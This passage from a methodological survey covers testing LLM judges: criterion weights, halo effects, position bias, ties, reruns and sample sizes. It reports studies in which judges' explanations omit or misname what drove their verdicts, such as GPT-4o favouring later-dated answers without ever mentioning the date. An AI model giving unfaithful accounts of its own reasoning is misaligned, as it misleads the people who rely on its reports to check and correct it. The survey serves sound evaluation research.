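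Agreement on correctness was well below the high average. When two of the 21 judges picked different winners, they agreed on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. They agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time. Agreement also tended to be lower on the attributes that best predicted the verdicts. So if two judges disagree about the Everest answers, they could easily be disagreeing about which temperature is right.

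The 85.9% also depends on the filter. When two of the 19 judges disagreed on the winner, both had a consistent view of an attribute in only 22% of cases. When each attribute was read once instead of twice on the same set of pairs, the judges agreed on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of verdicts, so agreement was no longer higher on attributes than on verdicts. The filtered comparison is also somewhat unfair because the judges gave each overall verdict only once. The result is best read as a claim about differences that both judges can reliably detect.

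### Whether the weights differ between judges

*JudgeProfile* then fitted a logistic model to predict each judge's verdicts from that judge's own attribute judgments. The models predicted about 82% of verdicts. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to two separate halves of the data, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had identical weights, random error alone lowered the correlation only to 0.944.

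The difference could still come from the attribute judgments, since each model used a different judge's. The researchers therefore refitted all the models with one shared set of judgments, taken from the majority of the judges. The correlation was 0.575, and the models predicted verdicts about as well as before, so the judges do seem to have different priorities. Even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and contradicted each other on none, they picked different winners in 14.5% of cases. Part of this disagreement may come from attributes they couldn't settle, or from differences of degree. The queries asked how large each difference was, but the analysis used only which answer had more of the attribute.

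For the same reason, these weights can't be converted into an exchange rate between points of clarity and points of correctness. High reliability also doesn't show that each attribute has the right weight. Many of the 87 attributes are near-synonyms, such as clarity and readability, and the penalty used in the fit can divide the weight among them in the same way every time.

At least one of the fitted weights matches a judge's behaviour on pairs where criteria conflict. Mistral-Small-24B was the only judge whose largest positive weight in the shared fit was for formatting. On the study's RM-Bench pairs, which set a plain right answer against an elaborate wrong one, it picked the right answer 29.7% of the time, the lowest score of the 21 judges. Those pairs were also used in the fit, but made up only about 2% of the data.

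### Replacing a judge's weights

A tester can also fit the weights to a set of reference labels, such as human preferences, and use the resulting weighted sum in place of the judge's verdict. *JudgeProfile* calls this reweighting, and it leaves the attribute judgments unchanged. With weights fitted on three quarters of each source and tested on the rest, agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% to 71.97%.

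More than a quarter of that gain comes from the RM-Bench pairs, where agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. The right answer in those pairs is always the plain one, so a preference for short answers is nearly enough to identify it. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. On JudgeBench's difficult questions, agreement fell from 73.22% to 70.86%, and the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. Kimi-K3 had probably worked out many of the answers when giving its verdicts, and a weighted sum of separate attribute judgments lost some of that reasoning.

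Reweighting also fits whichever preference the labels contain, so it can improve agreement with them without making the verdicts follow the instructions more closely. Choosing the more verbose answer, for example, matched 79% of the labels in one source and 27% in another.

The method needs few labels. With 256 from each source, it beat fine-tuning on the same labels for all four judges tested. With the full training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four.

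The study also compared its six-attribute rubrics with reweighting, which combined the judge's separate verdicts on the same attributes using fitted weights. The table's last two columns show how closely the weights behind the judge's verdicts matched the weights fitted to the labels, where 100 means identical proportions.

| Judge | Agreement: original | Agreement: rubric | Agreement: reweighting | Weight match: original | Weight match: rubric |
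|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 58.89 | 54.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 60.46 | 74.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 51.21 | 71.53 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 69.89 | 71.87 |

Of the four judges, all but Qwen3.5-4B moved closer to the target weights, though Llama-4-Scout moved only slightly. Naming a criterion in a prompt therefore changes the weights unpredictably. The experiment doesn't show how well a judge would follow a prompt that stated the weights.

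### Whether the verdict follows from the component scores

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked a simpler question: how well do a judge's component scores predict the verdict at the end of the same reply? Four judges compared answers to the Arena-Hard prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. A regression predicted each verdict $o_i$ from the five scores, and the measure of fit was

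$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. A second regression added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. Feuer and colleagues call the better of the two fits "schematic adherence".

| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and products | Unexplained |
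|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

They conclude that many judges fail to follow the rubric. For comparison, *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* fitted a separate regression to the judgements of each doctor in a group of Irish doctors assessing back pain. The median $R^2$ was 0.80 for current severity and 0.74 for future risk. GPT-4o-mini is close to that range, and the other judges are well below it.

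The judge's prompt gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. It includes an instruction to consider, before the verdict, how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a coding question and a poem, so a single regression over all questions would fit its verdicts badly.

A simple model shows how badly. Suppose the questions fall equally into five domains, and the judge bases its verdict on a different criterion in each, with no noise at all. If the five scores are equally variable and every two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the best single set of weights leaves this share of the variation unexplained:

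$$\tfrac{4}{5}(1-\rho).$$

With uncorrelated scores, that is 80%, for a judge that did exactly as it was told. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 40%.

But Feuer and colleagues also report rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If the scores for individual answers were that closely correlated, changing the weights could leave at most about 6% unexplained in this model, too little to account for the figures in the table. If the correlations arise mainly because the same models tend to do well on every criterion, the scores for individual answers could be much less correlated, and changing the weights could matter a great deal. Fitting a separate regression for each domain would settle the question. The paper defines such a measure, but its headline figures pool all the questions.

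Noise in the verdicts also lowers the fit. A tester can measure this noise by keeping the component scores a judge has already written and having the judge generate the verdict several times.

Invalid replies explain part of the result for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the program couldn't extract a score, it recorded "no preference", and a false tie in the component scores can't predict a verdict that names a winner. Extraction failed in 8% to 40% of cases for DeepSeek, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. For QwQ-32B, however, the rate never exceeded about 5%, yet more than half of the variation was unexplained.

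A high $R^2$ wouldn't show that a judge follows its instructions. If its verdict always matched its style score, the component scores would explain 100% of the variation, even if the judge had been told to weigh other criteria too. A low $R^2$ can show that the verdicts don't follow from one fixed set of weights, but only comparing the coefficients with the instructed weights can show whether the judge used the right ones.

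Converting verdicts to rankings hides the problem. When the overall and component results were converted to Arena-Hard's leaderboard scores, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variation. Like the near-perfect correlation with style in *Style Outweighs Substance*, this figure comes from comparing whole models, and averaging over many questions removes most of the noise.

### When the component scores are the problem

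A judge can combine its scores exactly as instructed and still neglect a criterion. Suppose that, because of a halo effect, its correctness lead is 80% the clarity lead and only 20% the real correctness lead. It then applies the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 perfectly:

$$0.6\,x_{\text{clar}} + 0.4\,(0.8\,x_{\text{clar}} + 0.2\,x_{\text{corr}}) = 0.92\,x_{\text{clar}} + 0.08\,x_{\text{corr}}.$$

A regression on the judge's own component scores gives weights of 60% and 40%, but a regression on accurate human grades gives 92% and 8%. A tester should run both, because a large gap between the results means that the problem is in the judge's component scores.

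It is unclear how strong the halo effect is in LLM judges compared with people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied this in essay scoring, preregistering the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, giving all five component scores in one reply.

Good essays tend to score well on every criterion, so a raw correlation between scores doesn't demonstrate a halo effect. Sunkavalli first fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion, then measured halo as the correlation between the prediction errors on different criteria. This correlation is positive when a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion tends to do so on the others.

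The LLM judges averaged 0.264 and trained human raters averaged 0.148. The gap of 0.116 just exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the human raters had scored English essays on different criteria, and their average combined two very different sets of essays, with figures between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other.

Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score the same English essays on the same criteria, analysed their scores and the human scores in one model, and found the opposite result.

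| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect on either set than the human rater with the stronger one. The human figures had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the human raters' scores had not changed.

The joint model probably caused much of that rise. With eleven judges and two people, its estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the judges. A person who thinks better of an essay than the judges do will score it above the prediction on every criterion, and the measure counts this as halo. In the Brazilian data, where the model combined many judges with a single set of human scores, the human figure was also high, at 0.48. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and notes that the second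 comparison was not preregistered and was made after the first result was known.

A smaller experiment in the same study compares two scoring formats instead of comparing judges with people. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a separate query for each criterion. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This test wasn't preregistered either, but it used the same essays and judges in both formats, so it is better evidence that scoring several criteria in one reply makes the scores more alike.

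## Whether a judge's explanation shows what decided its verdict

Reading the explanations that judges already write, or asking a judge which criterion decided, would take much less work than fitting weights, which requires hundreds of verdicts on designed pairs, but the explanation may not show how the judge decided. Suppose a judge picks the clear 85 °C answer and explains that it reads well and gives a plausible temperature, while the other answer is clumsy. The judge could have weighed both criteria, or it could have decided on clarity and added the remark about temperature because the prompt listed correctness.

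### Mention is not weight

Explanations usually fit the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. When a judge was wrong in *PRIMEAPE*, annotators could infer its verdict from 87% of its explanations, and only 2% pointed to the right answer. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge weighed the criteria as instructed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, compared what judges mention with what influences them. In 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, they labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the dates. GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the later date, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. For Qwen3-235B, the shift was 32 points, and 57% of its explanations mentioned the date. Someone who read only the explanations would conclude that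 the date influenced only Qwen3-235B, although it affected both judges about equally.

On pairs of creative texts, Qwen3-235B's shift was nearly the same, at 29 points, but only 5% of its explanations mentioned the date. So how often a judge mentions a factor can change greatly with little change in the factor's influence on its verdicts.

People's explanations have a similar problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises a 1977 argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people explain their judgments partly from theories about what influences them, so the explanations are accurate only when the theories are. When a judge's prompt lists the criteria, that list provides a ready-made theory of what influenced the verdict.

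### Comparing the named criterion with the revealed one

We can test a judge's explanations by asking it for a verdict and the criterion that mattered most, then comparing that criterion with the one we infer from its choices. We fit the coefficients $\beta_k$ on some of the questions. On the others, we multiply each coefficient by $x_k$, the chosen answer's lead on that criterion. We call the criterion with the largest product $\beta_k x_k$ the revealed driver, because it favoured the chosen answer most.

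This test needs at least three criteria. With two, each answer in a conflict pair leads on only one, so a judge that picks the 85 °C answer can hardly name anything but clarity. With three, the coefficients might be 2.4 for clarity, 1.0 for completeness and 0.4 for correctness. If the chosen answer leads by one point on both clarity and completeness but trails by two on correctness, multiplying each coefficient by the point difference gives 2.4, 1.0 and −0.8. Clarity has the largest product, so it is the revealed driver, and an explanation that names completeness is wrong.

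*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* reports a test of this kind on the four-attribute options described earlier. In the drugs theme, a model had to pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and then name the most important attribute. The researchers tested four models, each with and without reasoning. They fitted the weights on 400 problems per theme and checked them on 100 others.

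| Theme | Choices the fitted weights predicted | Named attribute matched the revealed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The fitted weights describe the choices reasonably well. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2% of choices, and counting the attributes on which each option led predicted 63.4%. The revealed driver depended little on the statistical model used, as two alternatives identified the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases. The LLMs also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, the LLMs named border thickness in only 0.2% of replies.

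However, the 61.0% match rate is closer to what random naming would produce than to the realistic maximum, although the models did better on policy. If low, medium and high levels were equally common, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the revealed driver about half the time, by a rough estimate. That rate is high because an option often has just one advantage over the other, which leaves only one sensible attribute to name. The realistic maximum is about 80%, because the study defines the driver by the predicted choice. When the model chooses the other option instead, it will normally name one of that option's advantages.

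Reasoning helped three of the four models in every theme. For example, GPT-5-nano's match on software rose from 36.8% to 55.2%. Ministral-3-14B did worse with reasoning in all three themes, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model.

### Near-ties and clear cases

According to the study, asking a judge to name a single attribute can exaggerate disagreement. If the chosen answer in the three-criterion example led by two points on completeness instead of one, the products for clarity and completeness would be 2.4 and 2.0. A judge that named completeness would be nearly right, but the test would count it as wrong.

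The named attribute differed from the revealed driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the two largest products, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest gap. Near-ties therefore account for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The 11.0% figure may make the models' explanations look more accurate than they generally are, because the gap tends to be largest when the chosen option has only one advantage, and those cases are the easiest to explain.

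The researchers then took 314 cases from three of the set-ups in which the attribute the model named differed from the one its choices revealed as the driver, and hid one attribute at a time. Hiding the revealed driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and hiding the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes must be noise, since choices differed about 27% of the time across reordered and repeated versions of the same problem. When the two disagree, a model's choices are a better guide than its report to what decided its verdict.

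These models were given the level of every attribute. A judge that reads real answers may also misjudge their clarity or correctness, so its explanations can be wrong for another reason.

### When models report their weights well

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from models that learned their weights through training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo. Each shopper had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 choices by each shopper but never the weights. They still learned the weights well: weights estimated by regression from the models' new choices correlated with the shoppers' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

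Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices, before and after further training on examples of accurate reports.

| Weights the models reported | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
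| Random weights learned in training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Their own weights for new shoppers | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results in the first row, because the original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices, gave reports on the same questions that had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights. The training on reports also improved reports about shoppers it had not covered. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people at about 0.80.

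But the correlations are weaker evidence about the size of the weights. About half of the random weights were negative, so a model could get a high correlation just by correctly reporting whether each attribute counted for or against an option. With weights spread evenly from −100 to 100, getting only the signs right would give a correlation of about 0.87. A judge's criteria normally all count in an answer's favour, and a tester wants to know how much each one counts. With two criteria, a correlation can't show this. A judge that reports weights of 60% and 40% when its choices imply 86% and 14% would get a perfect correlation, so a tester should compare the percentages directly.

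### A judge that can read its weights in the prompt

If a judge's prompt gives clarity a weight of 60% and the tester asks how much clarity counted, the judge can simply repeat the 60%. That answer will be accurate if the judge followed the instruction and wrong if it didn't, which is the case the tester needs to detect. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by never showing their models the weights.

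Changing the weights stated in the prompt can show that a judge is copying them into its report. Suppose the prompt lowers the weight on clarity from 60% to 40% and the judge's report changes to match, but the weight inferred from its choices is still 86%. The report then reflects the prompt rather than the choices. If the prompt states no weights, the closest comparison is the second row of the table, where the reports were only moderately accurate before the extra training.

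Later work with other models suggests that a judge can apply its weights consistently and still describe them badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

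It is also unclear what an accurate report is based on. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught their models to describe the weights without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study's strong controls but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. A judge with only stored knowledge might describe its usual weights correctly but be wrong about a verdict that departed from them.

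### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Another approach is to make the judge commit to its evidence first, so that the explanation can shape the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have won. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

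The researchers then planted a cue. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source. They compared three prompts. A plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and another told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

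1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It combines the scores, with equal weights by default, and gives a verdict with a one-sentence justification based on the notes.

The table shows how often two of the judges chose the summary that the labels attributed to a language model, out of 1,000 pairs.

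| Prompt | Gemma-2-9B, no labels | Gemma-2-9B, labels | Mistral-7B, no labels | Mistral-7B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 540 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Criteria before the verdict | 97 | 680 | 206 | 920 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 | 39 | 93 | 90 |

Telling the judges to consider four criteria gave little protection against labels. With that prompt, they called most pairs ties when there were no labels, but went back to picking a winner when there were. The criteria may also have made the explanations worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising it as detail, in 30% to 55% of cases under the plain prompt, 48% to 70% under the prompt with criteria, and 15% to 26% under Proof-Before-Preference.

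In another condition, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the correct ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases under the plain prompt, and in 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Some of those changes may be a reaction to the correction. When the labels were swapped from the start, Gemma-2-9B with the plain prompt still chose the same summary 800 times and Mistral-7B did so all 1,000 times, so the labels' content can't explain most of their preference.

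The main weakness is that Proof-Before-Preference produced ties in 82% to 94% of the pairs. Ties were usually correct here, but the labels would not have affected a judge that always answered "tie". The protocol still needs a test on conflict pairs with a definite winner. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

Writing the notes first doesn't guarantee that they decide the verdict either, because the judge can still see the summaries when it scores them. A tester could edit a note and let the judge continue, as in the experiment that replaces a judge's first score. If reversing the note on correctness never changes the correctness score or the verdict, the judge isn't basing either one on that note.

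### Using explanations to find missed errors

A judge's explanation is more useful for finding out what the judge noticed than what decided its verdict. Suppose a judge picks the 85 °C answer under a rule that should make the 70 °C answer win. If its explanation describes 85 °C as correct, the judge missed the error. If the explanation describes the temperature as too high, the judge noticed the error and chose that answer anyway.

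Omissions from an explanation are harder to interpret, because explanations leave so much out. For instance, when the prompt used by Pan and colleagues didn't specify the trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol gave no reason for most of the winners it named. When the explanation doesn't mention the temperature, the correctness-only control is the better check.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each explanation identifies the error planted in the wrong answer. A general remark that one answer is more accurate doesn't count, and neither does a complaint about some other fault. This check can also catch a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses human reasons as the standard instead. It reports that Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but its reasons matched people's much less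 often. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

A judge that names the planted error and still picks the wrong answer has given correctness too little weight on that pair. Its choices are needed to determine how little weight it gave and whether it does the same on other pairs.

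## Controls, sample size and reading the result

A judge's choices show how it weighs the criteria only if chance, answer order and formatting can't explain them. The protocol below combines the earlier tests and adds controls for all three.

1. State the rule, and use people's grades to work out which answer should win each pair under each prompt. Leave out pairs that the rule doesn't decide.
2. Build equal numbers of conflict pairs that each criterion should win. Add dominance controls, and null pairs in which neither answer is better on any criterion.
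3. Write the four main prompts, which cross two sets of weights with two listing orders. Write two or three rewordings of each, and have people confirm that they mean the same. Allow a tie in all of them.
4. Fix the model version, temperature, reasoning setting, layout and output format, and record them with the dates of the calls.
5. Before the first call, write down the main measure, the smallest effect that matters, the number of questions, and the rules for excluding pairs and replies.
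6. Ask about each criterion alone, in a fresh context, to find out which differences the judge can see.
7. Run every pair under every main prompt in both answer orders. Shuffle the calls, so that a change in the service during the test doesn't coincide with a change of prompt.
8. Repeat identical calls at least five times, on every pair or on a random sample.
9. Record each reply as first answer, second answer, tie or invalid, and keep these four categories separate.
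10. Calculate each rate with an interval that allows for pairs sharing a question, then compare the results with the table of patterns at the end of this section.

### Answer order and ties

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order can make a judge look much more consistent than it is. In a check described in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges compared 100 pairs of answers again in the same order and changed no verdicts. With the order swapped, each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

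If ties are allowed, judging a pair in both orders has four possible outcomes: the judge picks the same answer twice, picks the same position twice, calls a tie in one order only, or calls a tie in both. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a tester should report all four. In that study, four judges compared summaries of nearly equal length for 200 science articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries.

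When GPT-5-mini read the article first and had to pick a winner, it chose the same position in both orders, reversing its verdict, in 27.1% of pairs. Allowing ties cut these reversals to 12.8%, but in another 26.4% of pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. The share of pairs in which its verdict depended on order therefore rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, allowing ties reduced reversals in seven but increased total order dependence in six.

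A tie option can also change the verdicts of a judge that almost never uses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its dependence on order rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The option should therefore be the same in every prompt of a test. The layout should also stay fixed, because judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, and moving the article could reverse the bias.

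When the judges had to pick a winner, comparing the summaries on one criterion at a time made them more dependent on order in seven of the eight combinations. Having them write an analysis first and allowing ties then cut this higher dependence by 44% to 65%. But with both changes, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. That may be reasonable for summaries of similar quality. On a conflict pair with a definite winner, a tie is wrong, so a tester should report both how often the judge names a winner and how consistent it is.

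### Reruns and harmless rewording

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a judge perfectly repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, holding the model version constant. On the Arena-Hard prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of verdicts, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed on 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Most of the changes occurred in a minority of comparisons. On those where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which would catch most of these unstable comparisons.

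Rewording a prompt can change a verdict that stays the same when the original prompt is rerun. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two judges, running each prompt 20 times per question and judge. The answer that won most of the runs differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but running one prompt many times can't reveal this kind of change.

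In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale. Their LLM judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each was safe under a written policy. Three people had to agree that every rewording preserved the policy's meaning, including its exceptions and its threshold for a violation. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed in identical reruns from the share that changed after rewording.

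| Judge | Changed in identical reruns | Extra changes, three kinds of rewording | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were ordinary noise, and GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five, showed no changes beyond noise. But these figures don't apply to other prompts. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under this policy and the most affected under a second one, so a tester should reword the actual prompts in the test instead of relying on a published rate for the judge.

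Average rates also don't show which verdicts to distrust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for each pair. On two benchmarks, five judges compared answers in both orders under three versions of the instructions. The method takes the probability that judge $j$ gives to one of the answers in pair $i$ under condition $c$, and models it as

$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

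Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning. The condition's effect has a part common to the panel, $\delta_c$, and a part specific to the judge, $\kappa_{jc}$. A pair's sensitivity is the average change in probability that these condition effects would cause.

Ba and colleagues combine sensitivity with two measures of doubt into a risk score. Across five benchmarks, majority votes were wrong about 27% of the time, but only 14.7% of the time in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. Sensitivity can't explain all of this difference, because two of the benchmarks had no changed conditions. It did help identify one error that counting votes would have missed, where the whole panel agreed on the wrong answer but the pair's sensitivity was at the top of the scale.

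This method has two drawbacks as a test of weighing. The condition effects are the same for every pair, so the sensitivity score mostly reflects how close the panel's preference was, not whether the verdict on that pair changed. Also, one of the three instructions says that any material error should lose, which gives correctness more weight, so a good judge should change some verdicts. It is simpler to count how often each pair's winner changes under rewordings that people have checked.

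### Invalid replies

Leaving out replies that a program can't read can reverse a result. Weng and colleagues left out Gemini 3 Flash's unreadable replies, which gave it 7.6% extra changes in the table above. Counting each unreadable reply as a changed verdict raises the figure to 26.6%.

Turning invalid replies into ties is worse, because a tie is itself a verdict. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) describe a run of 612 comparisons in which their program rejected 211 replies because of formatting marks around the verdict. Under a neutral prompt, it rejected 22 of 102 replies about identical answers and 166 of 204 about answers that differed in quality. If these had been counted as ties, the 22 would have been correct and the 166 would have been missed differences. Under a stricter prompt, the program rejected only 23 replies, so the judge would have seemed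 much better at finding differences with that prompt. Usami and colleagues drew no conclusion about that judge.

Forcing a fixed output format usually prevents unreadable replies. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text replies were unreadable, mostly because the judge ran on until it hit the length limit, and a fixed format almost eliminated these failures. The tester should still set a maximum rate of invalid replies in advance, such as 1%, and treat a judge that exceeds it as untested.

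### Pairs with no winner

Usami and colleagues use the term "dark current" for a judge naming a winner when neither option is better. The term comes from light detectors, which produce a small current even in complete darkness. The simplest test for it is to show a judge the same text twice. In their main study, which used 102 benchmark questions, most combinations of judge and prompt produced no winners, and one produced two.

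An earlier version of the paper reported a dark current of 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but this combined pairs of identical answers with pairs of blank ones. The blank pairs made up exactly two thirds of the 120 calls, so they may account for the whole figure. The revised version separates the two kinds of pairs.

A harder test is to have judges compare two equally good answers in different words. Usami and colleagues wrote ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required elements, and built 60 pairs in which both answers contained the same elements. The judges could call a tie and saw each pair in both orders.

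| Judge | Calls that named a winner | Same answer both times | Same position both times | Winner in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 56.7% |

Llama and Qwen2.5-14B named a winner in almost every pair. Llama nearly always chose by position. Qwen2.5-14B did so in about half the pairs, and in most of the others it preferred one wording regardless of order. That preference may not be a mistake, because nobody checked whether people found the two wordings equally good. In a test of correctness and clarity, people should confirm that the two answers in a null pair tie on both.

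The same checklists also provide pairs of answers that differ by a known number of elements. The answer at each level contains everything in the level below plus one more element, so the evaluator should choose the fuller answer in any pair from different levels. Llama chose it in only 61% of calls when the answers differed by one element, and first reached 75% when they differed by four. Qwen2.5-32B chose it in 94% of calls when they differed by one.

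Usami and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-32B to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style or length. It then named no winners in the equal pairs, but it picked the fuller answer in only 50% of the pairs that differed by one element and called the rest ties. It still picked the fuller answer in every pair that differed by five elements. A stricter tie instruction can therefore hide small but real differences. In a test of weighing, it could make a judge seem to neglect a criterion when one answer's lead on it is small. Null pairs and pairs with small differences should use the same tie instruction as the conflict pairs.

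### How many pairs

Suppose we expect a judge to pick the right winner in about 70% of conflict pairs and want to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of independent pairs we need is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 323.$$

Estimating a single rate takes 323 pairs, so to report separately on pairs that correctness should decide and pairs that clarity should decide, we need 323 of each. If we count only pairs whose errors the judge can detect, and it detects the errors in 75% of pairs, we have to build 431 of each kind to end up with 323.

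Pairs that share a question are not independent, because a judge that knows how altitude affects boiling will tend to get all the Everest pairs right. The usual correction, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to benchmark scores, multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

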